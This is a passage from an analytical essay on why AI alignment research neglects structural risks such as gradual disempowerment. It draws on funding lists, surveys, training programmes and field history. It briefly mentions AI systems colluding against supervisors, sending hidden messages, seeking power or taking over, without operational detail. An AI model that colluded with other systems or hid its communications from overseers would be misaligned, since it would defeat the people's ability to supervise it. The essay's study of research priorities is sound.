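- seven on understanding or monitoring what happens inside models
- two on predicting a model's behaviour from theory or from its internal structure
- two on other approaches, namely clearer thinking about the risks and new ideas for aligning superintelligence.

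None of the 21 is about institutions, competition between developers or the gradual loss of human influence. Two involve several AI systems, which might collude against their supervisors or send one another hidden messages. In both, the danger is that AI systems escape human supervision, as in a misaligned takeover.

A structural project might have qualified as "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI". But Open Philanthropy set a high bar for that area and encouraged undecided applicants to choose another. It did the same for new ideas on aligning superintelligence, a core alignment topic. The funder seems to have been wary of projects without a clear experiment, whatever their subject. Many researchers have the same preference for quick feedback.

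Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not meant to identify the most important research. That bias is sensible for an individual funder, because someone who has worked on interpretability can tell a good interpretability proposal from a bad one. But it can perpetuate itself, because researchers who receive the grants become the experts whom funders consult about the next list, while a subject without grants produces few people qualified to judge proposals on it. The list is therefore poor evidence that structural research matters less.

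Open Philanthropy also sought work on structural problems through a separate call for proposals on AI governance and policy, which covered technical AI governance, policy development, frontier company policy, international governance, law and strategic analysis. A test that helps an auditor identify real safety research would fit under technical AI governance. The technical call also directed applicants to the British government's grants for "systemic" AI safety. But a machine learning researcher who read only the technical call would not have found structural risk among the subjects the funder wanted her to study.

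### Who pays for structural work

Arb Research lists the funders of the six multi-agent agendas, but not the amount each one gives. The funders include ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, and several philanthropic organisations.

| Agenda | Funders |
|---|---|
| Aligning to context | ARIA, OpenAI, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Aligning to the social contract | Google DeepMind, Macroscopic Ventures |
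| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Macroscopic Ventures |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Coefficient Giving, Google DeepMind, Cooperative AI Foundation |
| Aligned to who? | Future of Life Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Google DeepMind, Cooperative AI Foundation |
| Aligning what? | Future of Life Institute, Emmett Shear |

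Google DeepMind supports four of the six, more than any other funder, which counts somewhat against the view that AI companies avoid the subject. Coefficient Giving supports only one, although Arb Research lists it, usually under its old name, as a funder of at least seven agendas on evaluations. Coefficient Giving also paid for Arb Research's review.

The agenda that best matches structural risk, "Aligning what?", has the weakest support. Neither of its two listed funders is a company or government, and one of them, the technology entrepreneur Emmett Shear, also works on it. A researcher who wanted to join would have few places to apply, and losing one funder could end much of the work.

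Signs of change in 2026 are clearer in people's stated priorities than in their spending. Most respondents to the February summit's survey wanted more resources for preventing AI-enabled human takeover, but the organisers did not ask what they planned to fund.

### What newcomers learn

Training programmes can preserve the field's priorities without anyone intending it. MATS, one of the best-known, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers who supervise their projects, so what newcomers can study depends largely on which mentors are available. If mentors came forward in proportion to the number of people already in each area, there would be one trainee in "Aligning what?" for every 68 in evaluations, based on Arb Research's lowest estimates. The next generation would then have the same priorities as the last, even if every mentor thought structural risk was neglected.

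A programme can correct for this by looking for mentors in neglected subjects. The Dovetail fellowship, for example, trains people in agent foundations, which also has few researchers. Open Philanthropy's governance call offered money for training and mentorship, so someone could propose a similar programme on structural risk. But the few people able to teach it are also trying to do the research.

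Newcomers also need work they can show employers. A hiring manager can assess a benchmark result in ten minutes, but may not know how to judge a draft on automation and tax revenue. The trainee who wrote the draft learns that the subject is bad for her career, even if she thinks it is important.

### Hiring people or changing their minds

Companies could end up with researchers who put structural risk second by hiring people who already do, without changing anyone's opinion. If a company advertises for someone to make its models less sycophantic, people who worry mainly about institutions are less likely to apply, and the company has no reason to prefer those who do.

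A job can also change what people believe. Suppose an AI company hires someone who takes gradual disempowerment seriously. Her colleagues see it as a distant problem, her promotions depend on benchmark results, and she owns shares in the company. After three years, she may find the argument that aligned AI will solve the remaining problems more convincing, even though she has seen no new evidence for it.

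If AI companies mostly hire people who already agree with them, each researcher may have reached her view independently and for good reasons. But agreement among those researchers is weak evidence that the view is right, because the companies selected people who held it. If working at a company mostly changes researchers' minds, their reasons deserve more scrutiny, since they may have adopted those reasons because they were comfortable to believe.

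The evidence slightly favours hiring as the main influence at companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything", explaining that researchers work on what they choose. Altman has reasons to flatter his staff, and a company can still steer researchers through computing power and promotions. But his description fits the growth of control research, which began outside the companies and which they had little commercial reason to adopt. Tom Davidson also reached a sceptical view of gradual disempowerment at Forethought, which doesn't sell AI, so people can hold that view without being paid by an AI company.

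A better test would be to ask researchers about structural risk before they join a company and again a few years later, and to compare their answers with those of people who stayed at universities. Nobody seems to have done this. Funders could run a simpler test by including structural topics in their next technical call. If many alignment researchers applied, a lack of money had probably been holding them back. If hardly any did, their beliefs or skills would be the more likely explanation.

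## How far do the field's origins and habits explain what it leaves out?

Many alignment researchers formed their view of AI risk before any company hired them, often as students reading the same few books and websites. Most of that reading was about the goals a superintelligent machine might have, and little of it was about markets or governments. They may have gone on neglecting institutions out of habit, but they may also have had good reasons, some of which go back to the field's founders.

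### One machine with one goal

Alignment research grew largely out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI in 2000. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's prominent researchers credit his writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field.

One of Yudkowsky's main concerns was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system keeps making itself better at improving itself. If that takes days, one system outclasses everybody before companies, voters and governments can respond. Competition matters beforehand, because it may tempt someone to start the process carelessly, but afterwards nearly everything depends on what this one system is trying to do. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, popularised the standard illustration in 2003, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would use up everything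 else to make more.

Described like this, the danger is a problem for mathematicians and computer scientists. It involves an agent, a goal, and the question of which goals are safe, but no institutions such as parliaments or tax systems, so an economist who came across it in 2005 would have found little to work on.

Early writers also considered whom the machine should serve. Yudkowsky proposed that it should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes this as perhaps the most perfect form of a wider idea in alignment, that humanity has a hidden goal which AI must help people discover and achieve. The paper rejects this idea and argues that each of us has the detailed morality of our own culture and can't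 easily tell which parts of it other cultures share.

If humanity has a hidden shared goal, conflicts between people are mostly confusions that a wise machine could clear up. Otherwise, people will have to bargain, and the outcome will depend partly on who has more power. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) criticises alignment researchers for relying too much on "Mistake Theory", the view that people disagree because some of them are wrong, when they often disagree because they want different things. Even preventing extinction, which looks like a shared goal, requires choices about which costs are acceptable now and which parts of human life have to survive. The paper claims that the alignment community has "substantially underinvested" in collective-action problems of this kind.

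The criticism that the field imagines a single machine pursuing a single goal for all of humanity fits its first decade better than its present. Most alignment researchers now train models to follow the instructions of a company or a customer, and few are trying to work out what humanity as a whole would want. But they still mostly study one AI system at a time.

The founders did think about structure, however. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which many newcomers read, has a chapter on worlds with many competing AI systems, including one in which the economy flourishes but nobody is left to enjoy it. Yudkowsky later wrote a book about how institutions get stuck with results that no one wants. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson online for weeks. Hanson expected progress in AI to be spread across many firms, while Yudkowsky thought one project might suddenly leave the rest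 behind. The early writers therefore concentrated on one machine partly because they thought progress might be sudden and centralised, a belief that would justify putting institutions second if it were correct.

A commenter on gradual disempowerment suggested that the values of the field's first thinkers mattered too. The commenter thought that in most versions of the scenario, a few people with greatly enhanced abilities would still decide much of the future, so it would not be an existential catastrophe. People who care above all about humanity's survival will naturally spend less time on such a future than on one in which AI kills everyone, and evidence about the speed of AI would not settle that difference in values.

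### Ranking causes

The effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited money and time, gave the field its way of setting priorities. Effective altruists compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability, the same three quantities that determine how much good one more researcher can do. The movement began with causes such as malaria nets, and Transformer reports that it now dominates AI safety, partly because it took up the subject early.

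Ranking problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability doesn't always favour alignment. Any permanent catastrophe scores highly for scale, and gradual disempowerment would be permanent. Structural work is now also the more neglected, which counts in its favour. It scores worse on tractability, but the people judging that mostly know machine learning and may underestimate what an economist or a lawyer could do. Attendees at the February 2026 summit ranked AI-enabled human takeover first for extra resources. The method should give this sort of answer once one subject has many more researchers than another, though it took years to do so.

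The method of ranking causes may have delayed this answer because it requires deciding what counts as one cause. Effective altruists have usually treated AI risk as a single cause, and for a long time some of them understood it to mean accidents with the technology. Someone with that understanding who asked how neglected AI risk was would have counted the people working on accidents and missed that hardly anyone was studying what happens when an economy stops needing people.

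Effective altruists may also have misjudged their own community's views. For *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 250 active effective altruists in 2024. They expected the community to rate AI and other existential risks the most promising causes, with an average of 4.43 out of 5. The actual average was 3.84, below global health and animal welfare. Spending matched the predictions more closely than it matched members' actual views. AE Studio suspects that members inferred their community's views from the priorities of large funders such as Open Philanthropy.

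### Who joined the field

AE Studio also surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, asking what they thought and what they expected other researchers to think.

| Question | What researchers thought | What they expected colleagues to think |
|---|---|---|
| Should alignment be more multidisciplinary? | More than 55% agreed | Lukewarm |
| Will AGI arrive within five years? | Most did not expect it | Most would expect it |
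| Are alignment research and research on making AI more capable incompatible? | Mostly not | Mostly yes |
| Which technical approaches are most promising? | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | The same |
| Will researchers make significant progress on alignment before AGI? | Fairly optimistic | Pessimistic |

The researchers knew which technical work their colleagues admired but often misjudged their colleagues' broader opinions. This could help keep a habit going, because a researcher who would like to work with an economist may not suggest it if she believes everyone else in the office would find the idea odd.

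Researchers can want more disciplines involved without wanting to study institutions, though. In their written answers, several respondents called for collaboration with cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists, who mostly study individual minds. AE Studio used a language model to summarise these answers and chose which themes to highlight. The company promotes neglected approaches to alignment and admits to strong views on the question, so the summary may not be fully representative.

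In a survey of 125 people, almost nine in ten respondents were men, and most were under 30. The women were more likely to want a multidisciplinary field and slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics or something similar. They were also slightly less likely to see alignment as controlling AI instead of coexisting with it. This suggests that if the field had recruited different people, they might have chosen somewhat different subjects. But the sample included only about a dozen women, so a few changed answers could have removed the contrast.

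The survey has other weaknesses. AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, which researchers outside those communities seldom read. About 60% of respondents had been in the field for less than two years. AE Studio donated $40 to an organisation chosen by each eligible respondent, and 63 of the 93 recorded donations went to MATS or AI Safety Camp, which train newcomers. Many respondents had probably come through such programmes themselves. Most importantly, the published results compare technical approaches only with one another, so they can't show how these researchers ranked structural risk.

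Respondents also doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that its approaches covered the plausible options well. AE Studio suspects that they still favoured evaluations and interpretability because progress there is tangible, measurable and prestigious. Of these three reasons, prestige depends most on what colleagues already admire.

### An inward-looking community

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, give an outside account of how the AI safety community passes on its ideas. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and decides to work on risks from AI. She takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends her spare time reading safety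 papers on the community's forums.

At every step this student meets people who already share her picture of the problem, so she may never think of studying institutions, even if nobody discourages her from it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the study, noting that the community relies on trust and reputation and that its members risk all coming to think alike.

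But Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe only one community, leaving out parallel ones such as AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on harms AI is already causing. Without a comparison, the study can't show whether safety researchers think more alike than economists, who also read the same textbooks and hire one another's students.

Academics contributed to the isolation too. David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics had written off alignment as "very fringe". Safety researchers built their own system of forums, training and funding instead. Krueger says he has asked researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual machine learning venues. Some told him they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy, and some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

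That last answer makes more sense for alignment than for structural work. A researcher who studies sycophancy can find most of the people she needs in a few offices in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, but one who studies how governments depend on taxes needs economists and political scientists, few of whom read LessWrong.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes to reduce this insularity by requiring researchers to document their work and share it in a form outsiders can check. This would make errors easier to find in a paper about a single model, but it would do little to change which subjects researchers choose, because they can verify every claim they make and still never ask about institutions.

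The community also has an unwritten sense of what belongs to it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers a simple definition on which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. Work on structural risk clearly fits this definition, but the paper argues that safety researchers and organisations talk about their field in ways that are in tension with it. An economist who studies automation and tax revenue could therefore be working on AI safety, by this definition, without safety researchers seeing her as part of their field.

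### The quarrel over "accident"

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected in 2019 to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. Krueger (2023) made the objection much more forcefully in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thought the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change, and was dismayed that so few of his colleagues agreed.

Krueger thought both words misdescribe the people involved. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have predicted the result, when the developers were taking an obvious risk and should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thought the more likely culprit was an ordinary, somewhat selfish person who accepts a small risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit.

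Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that "accident" can assign blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" was the word that sounded as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, said "accident" made him think of an obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Krueger accepted that Shah had a good point, but feared that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that make them less careful.

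Rob Bensinger of MIRI had his own complaint about the word "accident", which was that it sounds minor, but he also worried about the alternatives. If researchers spoke of "recklessness", an engineer who didn't feel reckless might decide that the warning was not about her. The debate would then shift from the properties of AI systems to developers' psychology.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, defended the distinction because newcomers often assume that somebody must want a catastrophe for it to happen. He had to keep telling them that he meant a disaster its makers did not intend. He still came to agree with Krueger that accident and misuse don't cover every case. His example was a war in which both countries use powerful AI, each system does what its generals asked, and together the systems kill everyone. This isn't an accident in his sense, and he didn't want to call it misuse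 either.

They still disagreed about how much such cases matter. Byrnes thought they were edge cases that could usually be set aside, since he worried mainly about power-seeking AI that nobody intended. He wanted a technical plan, which he called a "manual", for building AGI safely. Krueger thought this goal was extremely ambitious and wanted more people to aim for something more moderate. He also thought it would be much easier for everyone to agree never to build AGI than to agree to build it only once it was safe. Byrnes answered that people could perhaps delay AGI, but not forever, so someone would eventually need the manual.

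Vocabulary can matter because different causes call for different remedies. One participant gave the example of guns. Better safety procedures prevent accidental shootings, better laws help prevent school shootings, and better relations between countries help prevent wars. Someone with only the first two categories in mind might never think of diplomacy.

But there are two reasons to doubt that the vocabulary is a major cause of the neglect. First, at least some newcomers did learn about structural risk. Another participant had first learned the term from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, which was on the reading list of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Second, when Shah and his colleagues set out their plan in 2025, they gave structural risk its own category and still left it out of scope.

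### Two patterns in conversation

Jan Kulveit thinks the problem has more to do with how people respond to the argument than with vocabulary. In February 2025, after a year and a half of conversations about gradual disempowerment, he described several patterns in the responses of intelligent people who could easily discuss other existential risks.

He called one of them a "shell game", after the trick in which a pea is always under a different cup. When he said that automation would take away people's economic power, they replied that the state would redistribute the money. When he said that a state which no longer needs its citizens' work might stop serving them, they replied that democratic institutions and cultural values would prevent it. When he said that culture might drift too, they turned to the economy or the government. Each reply was reasonable by itself. He found the pattern particularly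 common among specialists in one of these areas, whose theories assume the other areas will keep working.

These replies can form a circle, as in the haulage story. An economist says the treasury can tax the haulage companies and pay the former dispatchers. A political scientist, asked why the treasury would keep doing this, says voters will insist on it. A media specialist, asked whether those voters will still get honest news, says people will pay for it. But the former dispatchers can pay for news only if the treasury is still sending them money.

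Replies like these would be good if the safeguards were independent. Suppose that the economy, the state and culture each have a one in five chance of failing to protect people. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in only 0.8% of cases. If they always fail together because of a common cause, such as people no longer being needed, the figure is 20%. Three specialists could each be right about their own subject and still leave the overall risk uncertain by a factor of 25. Nobody knows how closely the three are linked. One commenter pointed out that modern societies support many people who produce nothing, which is some evidence that the safeguards don't depend entirely on economic need. Another replied that the people who do produce things care about relatives who don't, and that AI systems might have no such ties.

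The same thing can happen between research communities. Alignment researchers leave structural risk to policy researchers, but Kulveit and his co-authors found in early 2025 that policy researchers were mostly working on takeover and misuse. This is stronger evidence than Kulveit's conversations, because anyone can check what a group has published.

The other pattern, which Kulveit called "the flinch", is harder to establish. He says people's attention shifts from the argument to something more familiar. A researcher might agree that AI could make human work less valuable and then, instead of considering what that would do to the state, ask whether machines will ever replace people at giving massages. Others decide he is describing a world with several competing AI powers, or repeating Christiano's account of AI systems that seek influence, and answer that instead.

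Explaining disagreement as flinching can make the claim impossible to refute, because a critic who asks about details can seem to be avoiding the point. Those details are sometimes central, since the whole argument depends on machines being better than people at nearly everything. Kulveit was careful to say that his account was subjective, that his co-authors had not endorsed it, though some had noticed similar patterns, and that he did not really know what was going on.

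### Simpler explanations

The first person to reply to Kulveit told him to stop psychoanalysing people. This commenter had read the summary of *Gradual Disempowerment*, found the scenario unlikely and unimportant, and stopped there. The commenter weakly expected faster AI progress, more concentrated power, and serious difficulty in aligning AI with any goal, and doubted that society would keep roughly its present form through these changes. Someone with different expectations would have different reasons for stopping. Kulveit accepted that most people ignore most arguments, but he had been describing people who did engage with his.

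A second explanation is that this work takes too long to check. One commenter said that most of it is poor and slow to evaluate, so readers assume that anything new is probably useless. The commenter predicted that making the arguments 50% better would hardly help, while a strong recommendation from somebody prestigious would convince many people. Another objected that the paper's introduction takes only ten minutes to read. The first commenter replied that even ten minutes is a lot for a busy reader. They had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper themselves and still not found it easy, despite knowing the authors.

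Relying on a trusted person's recommendation is sensible when checking takes a lot of work, but it gives the established members of a community a great deal of influence over which new subjects get attention. An economist unknown on LessWrong may have a better argument than Kulveit and get less attention for it, while a member of the community who wrote on the same subject in 2025 at least had friends who would read the draft.

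A third commenter thought that most of the resistance was conscious and that people would defend it because they considered structural threats vague and other threats more obviously real and easier to start work on. This commenter wanted a detailed account of how the state or a democracy might look in five years, even if much of it had to be arbitrary. Researchers pessimistic about alignment had faced the same demand. When people didn't accept their abstract arguments, they responded with more detail and examples of failures, and the commenter now accepted some of the arguments and rejected others.

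If so, researchers apply the demand for detail evenly, since they have made it of alignment pessimists too. But it is hard to meet. Someone who had tried to write a detailed story put the chance of anything even roughly similar happening at 0.1%. A detailed story is always less likely than the vague outcome it illustrates, so readers who ask for details will get a scenario they can easily dismiss as improbable. They would do better to ask whether each step is plausible given the one before.

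Some readers may have another good reason to be slow to listen. For centuries people have warned that new technology would make workers redundant, and they have mostly been wrong about the long run. Anyone who says AI is different has to persuade readers to set aside a doubt that has usually been right. The word "gradual" may not help either. One commenter thought most people would imagine a process lasting decades, when with AI it might take months or years.

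Another commenter said the real problem was a lack of time. Many people read an unusual idea, agree with it, wish the writer luck, and never mention it again. On this view, Kulveit could persuade alignment researchers that he is right without any of them joining him. He would also have to give them a reason to drop their current work, which is harder.

Tom Davidson spent a couple of days on the paper and remained unconvinced, which makes him the best counterexample to the idea that everybody avoids the subject. People like him are probably rare, because few researchers have two days to spare for a subject they don't work on. Lack of time and first impressions therefore explain the typical response better than avoidance does.

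### Beliefs, training and employers

The fact that alignment researchers got their priorities from LessWrong doesn't show that those priorities are wrong. It is more useful to ask whether researchers change their priorities when the beliefs meant to justify them change.

Two of these beliefs matter most: how fast AI will improve and how few developers will control it. Someone who expects one project to pull far ahead within months has little reason to study how institutions decay over decades. Kulveit agrees that gradual disempowerment is most relevant if there is no sudden loss of control first. If researchers set their priorities by judgement, those who expect slower progress by many developers should care more about structural risk, whatever their training or employer. If habit or employment sets those priorities, researchers with the same expectations but different backgrounds should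 have different priorities.

Some evidence favours judgement as the explanation. The commenter who stopped at the summary gave speed and concentration of power among the reasons for stopping there. At the February 2026 summit, support for more work on misaligned takeover was also associated with expecting short timelines. Training alone doesn't determine researchers' priorities, since Critch and Christiano both came to the subject from mathematics and computer science but recommended different work. Krueger and Duvenaud, both machine learning professors, take structural risk very seriously.

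Other evidence suggests inertia. By 2020 most of the researchers Clarke and colleagues surveyed had become less convinced of a sudden takeover by a single system, the scenario that had justified concentrating on one machine. Yet in 2025 Arb Research still found few people working on groups of AI systems or on institutions. The field seems to have kept its focus after part of the reason for it had weakened. But this was not only habit, because researchers changed their methods a lot as the technology changed, moving from theorems about ideal agents to experiments on language models, though they mostly did not extend their subject to institutions.

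*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) provides the most direct comparison by training. It surveyed technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers, who rated four risk scenarios, including human extinction, biased decisions and the erosion of people's skills. The groups broadly agreed about which scenarios were more dangerous and which were closer. The only difference was that governance researchers thought the scenarios more imminent than the other two groups did. But technical researchers saw less value than sociotechnical researchers in studying the problems through research on people.

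That suggests that training affects researchers' choice of methods more than their judgement of danger. It would also explain how technical researchers can accept that a structural risk is serious and still not work on it, since much of the research would involve people and institutions, not models. The survey is only partial evidence, though, because skill erosion is loosely related to gradual disempowerment, and failing to find a difference between two groups doesn't prove that they agree.

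Temperament may also play a part. AE Studio found that personality and moral values predicted researchers' positions on alignment questions better than chance. How much researchers valued liberty was the most useful predictor of whether they supported slowing AI down. This is a reason for some humility about everyone's opinions, including those of people who favour structural work. But the company describes its surveys as exploratory, and some of the links are weak. Researchers who preferred to receive money sooner were slightly more likely to favour theoretical work, but the correlation was 0.19, which accounts for under 4% of the variation. Anyone who tests enough pairs of answers will find a few links like this by chance.

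People's backgrounds can also give them evidence. One commenter thought the disempowerment argument might be harder for Americans to grasp than for people from a country whose rulers care little about their citizens. After Alexander Lukashenko's disputed election in Belarus, large protests did not sway the government, apparently because the protesters had no bargaining power. People who watched this happen learned something about states that don't need their citizens' consent, and that knowledge isn't a bias just because a computer scientist in California lacks it.

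So a survey that compared researchers by background would not be enough, because background also shapes what people believe. Reading *Superintelligence* first may lead a student to expect a sudden leap in AI, and her later priorities will then follow logically from that belief. Changing what people know and seeing how their views shift would be more informative. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) has a suitable design. It surveyed 111 AI experts, distinguished safety researchers, academics and people in industry, and examined how exposure to different safety arguments changed their views.

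A similar study could first ask alignment researchers how fast and how centralised they expect AI development to be, and how they would divide ten new research posts between alignment and structural risk. It could then give half of them a detailed structural scenario and the other half an equally long alignment paper, and ask them to divide the posts again. If the scenario mainly changed the answers of those who expect slow progress and many developers, that would suggest their priorities reflect judgement. If it changed the answers of economists but of hardly any machine learning researchers with the same expectations, training would be the more likely explanation. The organisers should ask again a year later and check what the participants are working on, because people who agree with an argument often go back to what they were doing.
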